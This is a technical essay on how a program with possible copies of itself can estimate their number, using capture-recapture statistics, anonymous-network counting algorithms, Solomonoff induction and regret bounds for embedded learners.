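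The agent can apply Bayes' rule to the badges as it would to any ordinary evidence. Finding six badges in a sample of 30 is about five times as likely if there are 100 others as if there are 200, and about 18,000 times as likely as if there are 1,000.

The method assumes that the same individuals are present on both days, that all of them are equally likely to appear in a sample, that nobody loses a mark and that the counter recognises every mark. Programs could break the first assumption in a way that fish can't, because duplicating a copy also duplicates its badge if the badge is part of the copy's data. If every copy in the hall is duplicated overnight, there will be 200 copies, 40 of them with badges. A sample of 30 will still contain about six badges, so the estimate will be 100 when the true number is 200. Arrivals and departures make the estimate too high instead. If a fifth of the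 original 100 copies leave and new ones replace them, only 16 of the 100 will have badges, and the estimate will be about 125.

The method's assumption about copies that nobody has met is harder to justify. In the example, the counting copy met 6 others on both days, 14 only on the first and 24 only on the second, or 44 altogether. The estimate of 100 therefore includes 56 that it never met. The 56 comes from assuming that copies with and without badges had the same odds of turning up on the second day, since 6 to 14 is the same as 24 to 56. If some copies are more sociable than others, those with badges might have had twice the odds of those without, which would mean 112 unmet copies and a total of 156. If they had ten times the odds, the total would be 604. All three totals fit the observed numbers perfectly.

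Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021), in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation*, argue that every such estimate depends on an untestable assumption about how the individuals who appear in the data relate to those who don't. They apply their approach to lists of civilians killed in the Kosovo war and conclude that researchers who can't justify an assumption from the context should not give an estimate.

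Sometimes the context does provide a justification. *On the Challenge of Interpreting Census Data* describes a colony of pinnipeds (the group that includes seals and sea lions) where researchers could get within two metres of the animals to look for marks. Tourist guides regularly visited other colonies about 30 km away and would have reported any marked animals there, so the researchers could be fairly sure that few were leaving. A copy might similarly have a network plan showing that every machine is connected to the hall. Without one, it can only estimate the number of copies it had some chance of meeting.

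### Copies that follow from a theory

An agent can have evidence for copies that it will never meet and that no counter includes. Suppose theory A allows no copying, so that there is one copy, while theory B gives a probability of 0.8 to ten copies and 0.2 to one. The theories also disagree about something the program can test, such as how fast a ball falls in the simulated room. If they start with equal probabilities, the probability of ten copies is 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. The experiments then change it as follows:

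| Evidence from the falling ball | Probability of B | Probability of ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Favours A by 99 to 1 | 1% | 0.8% |
| None yet | 50% | 40% |
| Favours B by 4 to 1 | 80% | 64% |
| Favours B by 99 to 1 | 99% | 79.2% |
| Favours B by a million to 1 | 99.9999% | 80.0% |

The program has learned something about the number of copies by dropping a ball, but the number still isn't learnable. If A is true, the program will eventually become almost certain that it is the only copy. If B is true, the probability of ten copies rises to 80% and stops there, because the two versions of B make the same predictions about everything the program can observe.

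Comparing "ten copies" with "one copy" directly gives the same limit. Ten copies are possible only under B, whereas one copy is possible under both theories, with 5/6 of its prior probability coming from A and 1/6 from B. Once the results are practically impossible under A, they are six times as probable given ten copies as given one. The prior odds of ten copies against one were 2:3, so the new odds are 4:1, which makes the probability of ten copies 80%. Florens and Simoni describe the general method. They average over the quantity that the data can identify, weighted by its prior given the quantity that the data can't identify, and this makes the data informative about both.

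Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, calls this *indirect learning*. His example is a survey in which 787 people gave blood for an HIV test. The results were negative for 699, positive for 52 and missing for 36. If nobody knows why the 36 are missing, the infected share of the sample could be anything from 6.6% to 11.2%. A larger survey with the same problem would estimate the range for the whole population more precisely, but it would not show where in the range the true figure lay. Statisticians call such a quantity *partially identified*. Unlimited data would leave the two versions of B with their prior shares, 80% and 20%, as it would with any class of equivalent hypotheses.

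The 80% figure is therefore as trustworthy as its source. It might be a physical chance that B specifies, like the chance that an atom decays within an hour, and experiments on other processes might support it. But if B only allows for copying and the program assumed the 80% itself, a program that assumed 30% would end at 30%, and no experiment could show which figure was closer to the truth. Under SIA, the probability of ten would start at 87% and rise to about 98% as evidence for B accumulated.

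Indirect learning can also be an accident of the prior. Gustafson compares two models of the HIV survey, one of which assumes that infected people were no more likely than others to have a missing result. The survey can't test this assumption, yet the data raise its probability from 50% to 79%. The probability rises because the model without the assumption uses a prior that makes such a small share of missing results unlikely, whereas the other model treats every share as equally likely. A program could similarly come to believe it has copies if its prior happened to associate large numbers of copies with red lamps. Before trusting an indirect inference, the program should check whether it has a reason for the association.

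The most ambitious reason to believe one has copies comes from cosmology, since an infinite universe would probably contain duplicates of everyone. Gunter (2019), in *Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds*, thinks space probably is infinite, and adds the condition that no large-scale order prevents physically possible structures from occurring. Nobody will ever visit the duplicates, but the evidence for them would be ordinary evidence about the shape and contents of space.

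### Page's toy worlds

In some theories, the number of unreachable observers affects what a typical observer should expect to see. In *Can Quantum Cosmology Give Observational Consequences of Many-Worlds Quantum Theory?*, the physicist Don Page uses this to suggest a test of the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory against the single-history view, in which only one of the possible histories of the universe occurs and quantum theory gives its probability. He disagrees with the many physicists, including some early supporters of many worlds, who thought that no experiment could distinguish the two. He illustrates his argument with two toy models.

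In the first model, a history with observers has a quantum probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and a history without them has the rest. Observers are certain to exist if both histories occur, but almost certain not to exist if only one does. Their existence is therefore strong evidence against the single-history version.

The second model has observers in both worlds:

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum probability | 1 − 10⁻³⁰ | 10⁻³⁰ |
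| Number of observers | 10¹⁰ | 10⁹⁰ |
| What they see | A collapsing universe | An expanding universe |
| Probability × observers | About 10¹⁰ | 10⁶⁰ |

On the single-history view, world A almost certainly occurs, and the chance of seeing an expanding universe is 10⁻³⁰. On the many-worlds view, both worlds occur, and Page weights each observer by the quantum probability of their world. A typical observation is then about 10⁵⁰ times more likely to be of an expanding universe than of a collapsing one. He compares this to a lottery in which each world gets a ticket on the single-history view, while each observer gets one on the many-worlds view. If physicists were confident in the rest of the model, checking whether distant galaxies were receding would give them very strong evidence for one view or the other.

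Page also tries this with a simplified form of James Hartle and Stephen Hawking's proposal about how the universe began. In the single-history version, observers are extremely unlikely to see the universe expanding, while in the many-worlds version they are almost certain to. He calls the result highly speculative. One reason for caution is that the many-worlds version has infinitely many observers.

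A more basic problem is that the test depends on a disputed rule for reasoning about observers. Someone who accepts SIA will multiply each world's probability by its number of observers even if only one world occurs. This gives the last row of the table again, so for them the two views lead to the same prediction and the expansion of the universe favours neither. A believer in many worlds could instead average over the observers within each world, and would then expect a collapsing universe. In his 2008 paper on the insufficiency of the quantum state, Page himself suspected that an averaging rule would fit our observations best. So the test, like Srednicki and Hartle's, seems to evaluate a theory and a counting rule together.

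### Whether simplicity can settle the matter

Suppose the program's experiments have made theory B nearly certain, and B now implies outright that there are ten copies. Someone proposes theory B*, which has the same laws except that nine of the copies never exist. B and B* are observationally equivalent. Should the program believe in the other nine copies because B is simpler?

*Belief in the Implied Invisible* argues that it should, using the example of a photon that has travelled too far away for anyone ever to detect. You believe the photon still exists because you believe some simple, well-tested equations, which imply that photons don't vanish. Denying its existence would require an extra assumption, an exception to the equations. Similarly, B implies that the nine copies exist, and B* needs an additional rule to remove them. Simplicity here depends on the number and length of the laws,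 not on the number of things that obey them. If every additional object also counted against a theory, the program would have some reason to prefer B*.

A defence of simplicity that works elsewhere fails here. In *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, Kelly (2005) surveys the usual reasons for thinking simpler theories are more likely to be true and finds them all "wishful, circular, or irrelevant". He argues instead that starting with the simplest theory reduces the number of times you have to change your mind before reaching the truth. *Occam's Razor* also favours this view, and suggests that experience contradicts the hope that the truth is simple. But Kelly's argument and the strategy of trying hypotheses in order of simplicity, which Belot also discusses, both need data that will eventually correct a mistake. A program that starts with B will never have to change its mind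 about the nine copies, and neither will one that starts with B*, even though one of them is permanently wrong.

This gives some support to suspending judgement. *Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) compares two ways of reporting a quantity that the data can't settle. A non-Bayesian statistician reports every value that fits, which here would be "one or ten", while a Bayesian gives each value a weight that depends partly on the prior. Gustafson finds that the weights can improve estimates considerably, but he measures this by averaging over cases drawn from the same prior. In his HIV example, giving an untestable assumption a 50% prior probability reduces the typical error by 16% if the assumption holds in half of all cases, and increases it by 12% if the assumption never holds. Simplicity could help in the same way if the world tends to be simple, but B and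 B* will never show whether it helped in their own case.

But every successful theory has rivals like B*, which agree with it about everything anyone will observe and disagree about the rest. So a program that refused to choose between B and B* would also have to suspend judgement about the photon, and about whether the room exists while nobody is looking at it. If it accepts these because simple laws imply them, it has no obvious reason to make an exception for copies of itself. It should probably give implied copies about as much credence as the theory that implies them, while remembering that its preference for B over B* came from the prior and that no experiment has tested it.

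### Copies that leave no trace

Simplicity helps much less when the laws of physics don't determine the number of copies. The operator's coin could land either way under the same laws, so a program that knew those laws perfectly would still give ten copies a probability of one half.

Suppose the operator now provides a reliable counter for her own ten machines. A second operator, in an unconnected building, may have started a thousand more copies in identical rooms. The counter doesn't include them, the program can't meet them, and no law it has tested makes them more or less likely. If the program initially gave these copies a one in a hundred chance of existing, it will still give them the same chance after it has read every log, badged everyone it can reach and confirmed every law that applies in its room.

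## What copies that exchange messages can find out

The copies in the one-or-ten case cannot communicate. Suppose the operator gives every machine one cable for sending messages and one for receiving them. Whether ten copies can then find out that there are ten of them depends on whether anything makes them different.

Computer scientists have studied a very similar problem. An *anonymous network* is a set of connected processes, such as mass-produced sensors, that all run the same program and have no names or serial numbers. The processes have to work out how many of them there are. The analogy to copies of an agent is close, because processes with the same program and the same starting memory are copies, and the messages that a process receives are part of its observation stream. The main difference is that the program usually has to announce a single number and be right in every possible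 network, whereas an agent with a prior can report a probability. Researchers in this field also don't ask whether a process should treat its own existence as evidence.

### A ring of three and a ring of six

Suppose the operator connects some machines in a ring. At every tick of a shared clock, each copy sends a message to the next machine and receives one from the machine behind it. The copies all start with the same memory, M₀, and make no random choices. Let each message contain the sender's entire memory, which is the most it could tell its neighbour.

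| | Each copy in a ring of three | Each copy in a ring of six |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1: sends | M₀ | M₀ |
| Round 1: receives | M₀ | M₀ |
| Memory after round 1 | M₁: "I began with M₀ and received M₀" | M₁ |
| Round 2: sends | M₁ | M₁ |
| Round 2: receives | M₁ | M₁ |
| Memory after round 2 | M₂: "I had M₁ and received M₁" | M₂ |

The nine copies' memories stay identical after every round. If the memories match after one round, all the copies send the same message in the next, so they all receive the same message and their memories match again. A program that announces "three" after 50 rounds in the ring of three will therefore also announce "three" after 50 rounds in the ring of six.

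A copy might try to measure the ring by sending a message with a counter that each machine increases by one, and waiting for the message to return. In the ring of three, its message returns with the counter at three. In the ring of six, a message from the copy three places back also arrives with the counter at three. The two messages are identical, so the copy can't tell whether the one it receives is its own.

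The one-or-ten case works the same way if the operator plugs a lone machine's outgoing cable into its own incoming socket. A lone copy receives whatever it has just sent, and so does each of ten copies in a ring, because its neighbour has just sent the same thing. Premise 2 of the four-premise argument still holds, and the odds stay at 1:1 however many messages the copies send. If the operator instead left a lone machine's cables unplugged, the first message to arrive would prove there were ten copies. That message would not help a copy distinguish ten from twenty.

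Dana Angluin published the basic symmetry argument in 1980. She asked whether identical processes could choose a leader, meaning one process that all the others recognise as special. *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks* (Itai and Rodeh, 1990) explains her example of a ring of four processes in which opposite processes are always in the same state. If one decides that it is the leader, the one opposite decides the same, so the ring has either two leaders or none.

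In *Naming and Counting in Anonymous Unknown Dynamic Networks*, Michail, Chatzigiannakis and Spirakis (2012) proved the corresponding theorem about counting, that without a leader no deterministic program can count the copies in every anonymous network. Suppose a program correctly announces *n* and halts after *k* rounds in a ring of *n* copies, where *k* is at least *n*. They put the same program in a ring of *k* + 1 copies. After *k* rounds, a copy has heard only from copies within *k* steps, which all look the same in both rings, so it halts and wrongly announces *n*. The size of the larger ring doesn't have to be a multiple of the smaller one's, which will matter once the copies can make random choices.

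### One copy that is different

Counting the copies in a ring becomes easy if one copy starts out different from the rest, perhaps because the operator has written "leader" in its memory, and all the copies know that there is exactly one leader. Only the leader sends out the message with the counter, so it knows that the message that comes back is its own. If the copies share a clock, the message doesn't need a counter. In Itai and Rodeh's method, the leader sends a single bit around the ring twice, and every copy can work out the size of the ring from the time between the two passes.

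*Efficient Counting and Simulation in Content-Oblivious Rings* (2026) gives a method for rings where messages have no content, so a copy can only notice that a pulse has arrived. If one copy is the leader, the *n* copies can still count themselves, using a number of pulses proportional to *n*^1.5. Each copy also learns how many places it is from the leader, and so which copy it is.

In other networks, the copies can learn how many they are without learning which is which. Michail and colleagues use a star-shaped network with the leader in the centre, where each process has to send the same message to all its neighbours. The leader can count the replies and announce the total. But the outer copies start the same and always receive the same messages from the centre, so nothing can ever distinguish them.

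For other fixed networks, Michail and colleagues have each copy find its distance from the leader and then pass a partial count towards the leader. Each copy adds one for itself to the counts it receives from copies further out, and divides the total equally among its neighbours nearer the leader. Suppose the leader has two neighbours, and a fourth copy is connected to both. The fourth copy sends 1/2 to each. They each add one and send 1½ to the leader, which adds one for itself and gets 1 + 1½ + 1½ = 4.

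Counting is harder if the connections change unpredictably from round to round. Michail and colleagues conjectured that a leader would not be enough in such a network. According to Kowalski and Mosteiro (2021), in *Polynomial Anonymous Dynamic Distributed Computing without a Unique Leader*, other researchers later disproved this, at first with methods that took exponentially long. Kowalski and Mosteiro's own method takes a number of rounds that grows slightly faster than *n*⁴. Di Luna and Viglietta (2022), in *Computing in Anonymous Dynamic Networks Is Linear*, reduced this to a small multiple of *n* and proved that no method can do better than roughly 2*n*. They compare their results with earlier ones for easier networks:

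| Network | Rounds needed | With ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Changing, every copy has its own name | at most *n* + 1 | 11 |
| Fixed, one leader | 2*n* | 20 |
| Changing, one leader, copies don't know when they have finished | 2*n* − 2 | 18 |
| Changing, one leader, copies halt | 3*n* − 2 | 28 |

Their method shows what the leader contributes. They sort the copies into groups whose members have had the same history so far, and compare how many messages pass between the groups. If each member of group A receives *a* messages from group B, and each member of B receives *b* from A, then:

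(size of A) × *a* = (size of B) × *b*

The equation holds because both sides count the same connections. It gives the ratio of the two sizes but not the sizes themselves. If one group is known to contain only the leader, its size is 1, and the ratios determine the other sizes. The frequencies in the red and blue rooms likewise gave proportions but not totals.

The copies therefore have to know how many leaders there are. Kowalski and Mosteiro construct a network of five, with one leader and four ordinary copies, and a network of ten, with two leaders and eight ordinary copies. In both, every leader has four ordinary neighbours, and every ordinary copy has one leader and one ordinary copy as neighbours. An induction like the one for the rings shows that leaders have the same history in both networks, and so do ordinary copies. The copies can work out that there are four ordinary copies for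 every leader, but not whether there are five copies or ten. Even a rough estimate is unreliable, because an answer of 7 would be off by a factor of about 1.4 in either network, and larger versions of the second network can make the error arbitrarily large.

### The shape of the network

A network can also make copies distinguishable if some have more connections than others. Fokkink and Samsom note in *Variations of the Itai-Rodeh Algorithm for Computing Anonymous Ring Size* (2019) that identical processes can count themselves in any network without loops by starting from its ends and working inwards.

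Suppose the operator connects four machines in a line with two-way cables. Each copy at an end detects only one neighbour and sends it the number 1. Each middle copy adds one for itself and sends 2 to the other middle copy. Both middle copies now know that there are two copies on each side of the cable between them, or four altogether, and can pass the total back to the ends. If the line were closed into a ring, every copy would have two neighbours and would wait forever for one of them to start, so the method would give no answer rather than a wrong one.

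Few networks are as regular as a ring. *What can be computed in average anonymous networks?* (2026) studies what deterministic processes can do when they are connected at random. It calls a program *sound* if all the processes can detect whenever it has failed to find an answer. An agent that can't rely on having a convenient network would at least want its method to be sound.

### Random names

Copies in a ring can make themselves different if each has its own source of randomness. Suppose each of ten copies tosses a coin 20 times and uses the results as its name. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible names and 45 pairs of copies, so the probability that at least two copies share a name is about 45 ÷ 1,048,576, or 0.00004. If all the names are different, each copy can send its name around the ring with a counter, and the counter will read ten when the name comes back.

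Each copy's randomness has to be private. If ten copies shared a starting number, as they do in the original one-or-ten case, they would all choose the same name every time. Ordinary software has this problem too, because copying a running program usually copies the state of its random-number generator.

Random names make mistakes unlikely but not impossible. In a ring of six, the copies might draw the names A, B, C, A, B, C. Each copy then sees its own name return every three places, with the same two names in between, exactly as it would in a ring of three. This requires three of the names to match the three opposite them, which has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸. A copy that began with even odds between three and six and sees its name return after three places should favour three by about 10¹⁸ to 1.

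The copies can keep adding a random bit to their names in every round. If there are three of them, the odds in favour of three grow eightfold each time, because a ring of six has a one-in-eight chance of producing three more matches. If there are six, a mismatch will almost certainly turn up eventually and rule out three. So the copies can learn the size of the ring in the same sense as the number of balls in the urn, although copies in a ring of three never become completely certain.

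The same method works in the one-or-ten case with the cables plugged in. A lone copy that sends out 20 private coin flips always gets the same 20 back. If there are ten copies, each receives its neighbour's flips, which match its own with a probability of about one in a million. After a match, a copy that began with even odds should favour a single copy by about a million to one. A copy that began at 10:1 in favour of ten, as SIA implies, should still favour a single copy by about 105,000 to 1.

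Copies need both private coins and cables to learn how many of them exist by exchanging messages. Without private coins, each copy receives only messages identical to the one it just sent. If the copies have private coins but no cables, the flips count as evidence about the number of copies only under a rule like FNC.

### What Itai and Rodeh proved

Itai and Rodeh worked out to what extent private randomness lets *n* identical processes in a ring announce the ring's size. Their results depend on whether the processes *halt*, meaning that they settle on an answer and stop for good, or only fall silent, sending nothing more unless a new message arrives.

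| What the program has to do | Whether it is possible |
|---|---|
| Halt, and never give a wrong answer | No. A program that achieves this for rings of *N* can't also achieve it for rings of 2*N* |
| Halt, and be right with at least some fixed probability in rings of every size | No, if messages can take any length of time to arrive. This holds however low the probability |
| Halt, and never give a wrong answer, when the processes know that *n* is at least *N* and less than 2*N* | Yes, in a finite time on average |
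| Fall silent without halting, with a probability of error below any chosen level | Yes |

Fokkink and Samsom explain the first result with scissors and glue. They take a run of the program that ends with the right answer in a ring of *N*, cut the ring open, copy the resulting line, and join the two lines into a ring of 2*N*. If the random choices in both halves happen to match those in the original run, both halves repeat that run and announce *N*. This has a positive probability, so the program is sometimes wrong.

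The second result uses a much longer ring. Suppose the random choices made in any given stretch of the ring have a one-in-a-billion chance of leading a process there to halt and announce *N* before any message from outside the stretch can reach it. A ring with ten billion separate stretches will then almost certainly contain at least one such process. Longer names reduce the chance for each stretch, but an even longer ring makes up for it. *Content-Oblivious Leader Election on Rings* (2024) points out that halting processes therefore can't reliably choose a leader either unless they know something about the ring's size, since a leader could count the processes. Kowalski and Mosteiro prove a similar result for anonymous networks with no leaders or an unknown number of them.

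The third result holds because a ring with repeating names can be mistaken only for a ring whose size divides its own. If the processes know that there are between ten and nineteen of them, no possible size is a multiple of another. Ten is a multiple of one, so in the one-or-ten case a lone copy can never rule out that nine others exist with the same flips. But the second result doesn't apply to that case, because it needs rings of unlimited size. With only two possible sizes, the copies can halt after comparing 20 flips and very rarely be wrong.

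For the fourth result, each process starts by estimating that the ring has two members. It sends a message containing its estimate and a random bit, and the message travels a number of places equal to the estimate. If the process where it stops has drawn a different bit, the message can't have returned to its sender, so the estimate was too small and the receiving process raises its own by one. If the bits match, the processes repeat the test with new bits. The estimates never exceed the true size, and eventually they all agree and the messages stop. If *n* is the number of processes and *r* the number of tests, the probability of ending with too small an estimate is at most 2 to the power −*nr*/2, which is about one in a million for ten processes and four tests. An observer who could see every cable could tell when the calculation had finished, but the processes never can, because they can't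 rule out that a correction is still on its way.

Fokkink and Samsom found that drawing a new name for each estimate, as this method does, makes errors more likely than keeping the first name. Five processes that each use a single coin flip as a name get the right answer about 94% of the time if they keep their names. If they draw new names for each estimate, and test every estimate in turn, the figure falls to 82%, because each new draw is another chance for all the names to match.

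An individual copy can do better than the second result suggests, because Itai and Rodeh count a run as a failure if even one process gets the wrong answer. Suppose that for each distance *d* in turn, every copy draws a new random name of *d* + 10 bits and compares it with the name drawn by the copy *d* places back. The first time the two match, the copy settles on *d* as the size of the ring, but it keeps drawing names and passing messages so that the others can do the same. Its total chance of a false match is less than 2⁻¹¹ + 2⁻¹² + 2⁻¹³ + ..., or about 0.1%, however large the ring is. In a ring of a million, nearly a thousand copies will probably be wrong, so the program fails by Itai and Rodeh's standard, but any particular copy can be 99.9% confident in its answer.

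### Copies outside the network

All these methods count the processes that take part. If a machine in the ring runs another program that draws names and passes on messages in the same way, the copies will count it as one of themselves. They could question it, but a good enough imitation would answer correctly.

The methods also assume a connected network, in which a message from any process can eventually reach every other. If the operator builds two separate rings of three, every copy can correctly conclude that its ring has three members, but it cannot detect the other three copies, even with a leader in each ring or private coins.

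## What the convergence guarantees of universal and embedded learners cover

A copy with no network and no records can learn only from its own stream of observations. The most general method for doing this is *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed around 1960. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express, so it might seem able to learn things that a program with four hypotheses about a lamp cannot. Researchers have designed theoretical agents around it, including some that model themselves as part of the world.

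### Solomonoff's theorem

Write each red flash as 1 and each green flash as 0, so that an observation stream is a string of bits. Now take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it a program made of random coin tosses. Any particular 100-bit program turns up with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and any particular 101-bit program is half as likely. The *universal prior* *M*(*x*) is the probability that the computer's output begins with the string *x*:

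*M*(*x*) = the sum of 2^(−length of *p*) over all programs *p* whose output begins with *x*

The method gives more weight to short programs, and therefore to simple explanations. To forecast the next flash after seeing *x*, the learner compares *M*(*x* followed by 1) with *M*(*x* followed by 0).

Suppose the flashes come from a process μ, which may be random, but whose probabilities some program can compute. Solomonoff's theorem is then:

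expected total of (μₙ − *M*ₙ)² ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × *K*(μ)

- μₙ is the true probability that flash number *n* is green, given the flashes before it, and *M*ₙ is the learner's probability for the same thing.
- The total runs over every flash, without end, and "expected" means averaged over all the streams that μ might produce.
- *K*(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ's probabilities.
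- ln 2 is about 0.693, so the factor in front of *K*(μ) is about 0.35.

*Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives the bound in this form. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) adds a constant to the bound because there are many versions of *M*. The constant does not depend on μ.

If the shortest program for the lamp has 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most about 347, ignoring the constant. A forecast that is off by 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01, so on average the learner can be off by at least that much on at most about 35,000 flashes, or 24 days of flashes, however long the lamp runs.

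The proof relies on *M* never falling too far below μ. The shortest program for μ contributes to *M*, so *M*(*x*) is at least 2^(−*K*(μ)) times μ(*x*) for every string *x*. The logarithm of μ(*x*) ÷ *M*(*x*) is therefore at most *K*(μ) × ln 2. This logarithm is a sum with one term for each flash, and each term measures how much better μ forecast that flash than *M* did. On average, each term is at least twice the squared error, which gives the bound its factor of one half.

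Every quantity in the proof is a probability of flashes. The theorem guarantees good forecasts of the next flash, whichever program produces the stream, but it does not guarantee that the learner will identify the program. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that if the stream is deterministic, the learner will eventually forecast any number of future observations correctly with a probability close to one, but these are still observations by the same copy.

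Bauwens and Kuznetsov extend the guarantee to streams that are only partly predictable. In their example, a learner classifies film files as colour or black and white and sees the right answer after each attempt. The contents of a film are very hard to predict, but if a simple and fast enough rule classifies films correctly, the total squared error of the learner's answers stays bounded. A learner could similarly practise predicting copy counts from descriptions of many launches, finding out after each how many copies had run. This would work if something in the descriptions determined the number. In the one-or-ten case a fair coin determines it, so the learner would discover only that about half the launches produced ten copies.

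### Odds of 32 to 1

Suppose the shortest program that simulates a world with one copy has 500 bits, and a program for a ten-copy world needs five more bits for an instruction to run everything ten times. They contribute 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and 2⁻⁵⁰⁵ to the universal prior, so the odds are 32 to 1 in favour of one copy. Both programs print the same lamp colours, so no flash can rule out one without ruling out the other, and if both remain after a million years, the odds between them are still 32 to 1. If there are ten copies, the learner gives the truth a probability of about 3%, counting only these two programs.

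This is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem. The process μ is the distribution of one copy's observations, and the 500-bit program computes it correctly even if the operator has started all ten machines. The error bound is therefore the same whichever way the coin landed, and the learner's forecasts improve just as quickly in the world to which it assigns low probability.

The five bits also depend on the programming language. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the universal prior's only parameter is the choice of universal computer, and that predictions succeed in the long run even for terrible choices. That guarantee does not cover the odds between one copy and ten. In a language where every program runs ten times unless five extra bits prevent it, the odds would be 32 to 1 in favour of ten copies, and no observation would correct those odds either.

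The number of copies can also affect these weights because the learner has to predict what one particular observer sees. A program that simulates a whole building must also specify which machine's lamp to print. If specifying any of the ten machines takes the same number of bits, one program works for the one-copy world and ten work for the ten-copy world, which reduces the odds from 32:1 to 3.2:1, much as SIA would. But if a program needs extra bits only when there are several copies, picking out one of ten takes about 3.3 bits, so each of the ten programs is a tenth as likely and the number of copies cancels out. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how the shortest programs work, and some copies may be easier to specify than others. *Law without law* (Müller, 2019) avoids the problem by making the probabilities of an observer's next state depend only on its present state, not on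 any facts about a world.

### When ignorance of the count costs nothing

Agents that act need a different kind of guarantee, based on *regret*, which is the value an agent loses compared with one that knew the true hypothesis from the start. A class of environments is *learnable* if a single policy's average regret per round tends to zero in every environment in the class. An agent can achieve this without identifying its environment, as long as it learns what to do.

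Suppose the program earns a point each time it guesses the colour of the next flash, and the lamp is either 70% red or 30% red. The program guesses whichever colour has been more common so far, and picks at random if they are tied. Over an unlimited number of flashes, it will guess the less likely colour about three times on average. Each of these guesses lowers its expected score by 0.4 points, so its expected regret never exceeds 1.25 points. Averaged over 1,000 flashes, that is about a thousandth of a point per flash.

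Adding the two copy-count hypotheses gives four environments instead of two, but the best guess is still whichever colour the lamp favours. A program that is completely wrong about the number of copies therefore earns as many points as one that is right.

The universal learner has a similar guarantee. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities makes *E* mistakes on average, the universal learner makes at most this many more:

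*K*(μ) × ln 4 + √(2 × *E* × *K*(μ) × ln 16)

In a million flashes of a lamp that is 70% red, the best forecaster makes about 300,000 mistakes. If a 100-bit program can compute the lamp's probabilities, the universal learner makes at most about 13,000 more, or 1.3% of the flashes. Over a hundred million flashes, the limit on extra mistakes falls to 0.13% of the flashes.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* proves a comparable result for other losses, as long as they have a fixed maximum and depend only on the learner's decision and the observation that follows. Theories of learning agents usually build this restriction into their definitions. For example, Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define a *percept*, what an agent receives at each step, as an observation together with a reward, so the agent sees every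 reward that counts.

### A fund shared with unseen copies

Now suppose the program cares about the total credit of all its copies, minus whatever comes out of their shared fund. Each round, it chooses whether to pay. Paying takes 4 in total from the fund, however many copies are running, and gives each copy 1 credit. The copies run in lockstep, so they all make the same choice, and none can see the fund or the others' credit.

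Paying costs 4. With one copy it produces 1, a net loss of 3, and with ten copies it produces 10, a net gain of 6 that the program misses if it refuses.

| Policy for 1,000 rounds | Regret with one copy | Regret with ten copies |
|---|---|---|
| Always pay | 3,000 | 0 |
| Always refuse | 0 | 6,000 |
| Pay in two-thirds of rounds | 2,000 | 2,000 |

No policy can keep worst-case average regret below 2 per round. Each copy has the same probability of receiving any given stream in both worlds, so any policy leads to the same expected share of paid rounds, *q*, in both. The average regret is 3*q* with one copy and 6(1 − *q*) with ten. Twice the first plus the second is always 6, so they cannot both be below 2. The two environments therefore do not form a learnable class.

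An agent with a prior can still choose whether to pay. Taking the operator's coin as the source of its probabilities, it should pay if its credence in ten copies is above one third. With even odds it pays, and loses 3 every round if there is only one copy. With odds of 32 to 1 against ten copies it refuses, and loses 6 every round for as long as it runs if there are ten. Rewriting the universal prior in the language that favours ten copies would reverse that refusal. The choice of language can therefore permanently change what the agent does, even though it had no lasting effect on the forecasts.

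Researchers often add exploration when an agent's beliefs prevent it from learning. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses agents that wrongly believe any change in their behaviour would be catastrophic, and so never try anything that could prove them wrong. One remedy is *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. Eventually the agent changes its behaviour and finds that no catastrophe follows.

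Thompson sampling does not help with the fund. If the program starts with even odds, it pays in about half the rounds, at an average cost of 1.5 a round with one copy and 3 with ten. It quickly learns that its own credit goes up by 1 when it pays and stays the same when it refuses. But it sees the same results whether there is one copy or ten, so the odds never change and it never settles on the better action.

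A display that showed the total credit paid out in each round would solve the problem. The program could pay once and see whether the total was 1 or 10. The experiment would cost 3 if there was one copy and nothing if there were ten, and every later decision would be right.

### Agents that model themselves

The guarantees so far apply to agents that do not appear in their own hypotheses. The best-known universal agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, combines a version of Solomonoff induction with planning, but treats itself as separate from its environment. Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to a person playing a video game. An *embedded learner* instead has hypotheses about a world that contains it, and such a world could easily contain more than one copy of it.

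Wyeth and Hutter study an agent that uses the universal prior to model its own actions along with its percepts. In one of their test environments, the reward is the agent's latest action. They prove that the unmodified prior can fail to learn this if an adversary chooses the actions, but they don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever cause the failure. If the forecasts are rescaled so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to one, the agent learns to predict any deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts.

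If an agent's environment shows every action back to it, the agent might be looking in a mirror, or through a window at a duplicate of itself doing the same thing. Wyeth and Hutter's theorem guarantees correct predictions in either case, so an agent that learned to predict correctly would still not know whether it was looking at a copy.

Meulemans and colleagues give copies a more prominent role. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a *universe*, defined as a probability distribution over the complete history of one agent's actions and percepts. They illustrate the advantage of this with the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays once against an exact copy of itself. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. An agent that treats the copy's choice as independent of its own will defect. Their agent treats its own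 choice as evidence about what the copy will choose, so it expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

In that story the agent has proof that its opponent is a copy, but an embedded learner could also discover this. Suppose the agent starts with even odds between playing a copy and playing a stranger who cooperates at random half the time. If the opponent's move matches its own in all ten games they play, the odds become 1,024 to 1 in favour of a copy. The agent can learn this because its percepts include the opponent's moves.

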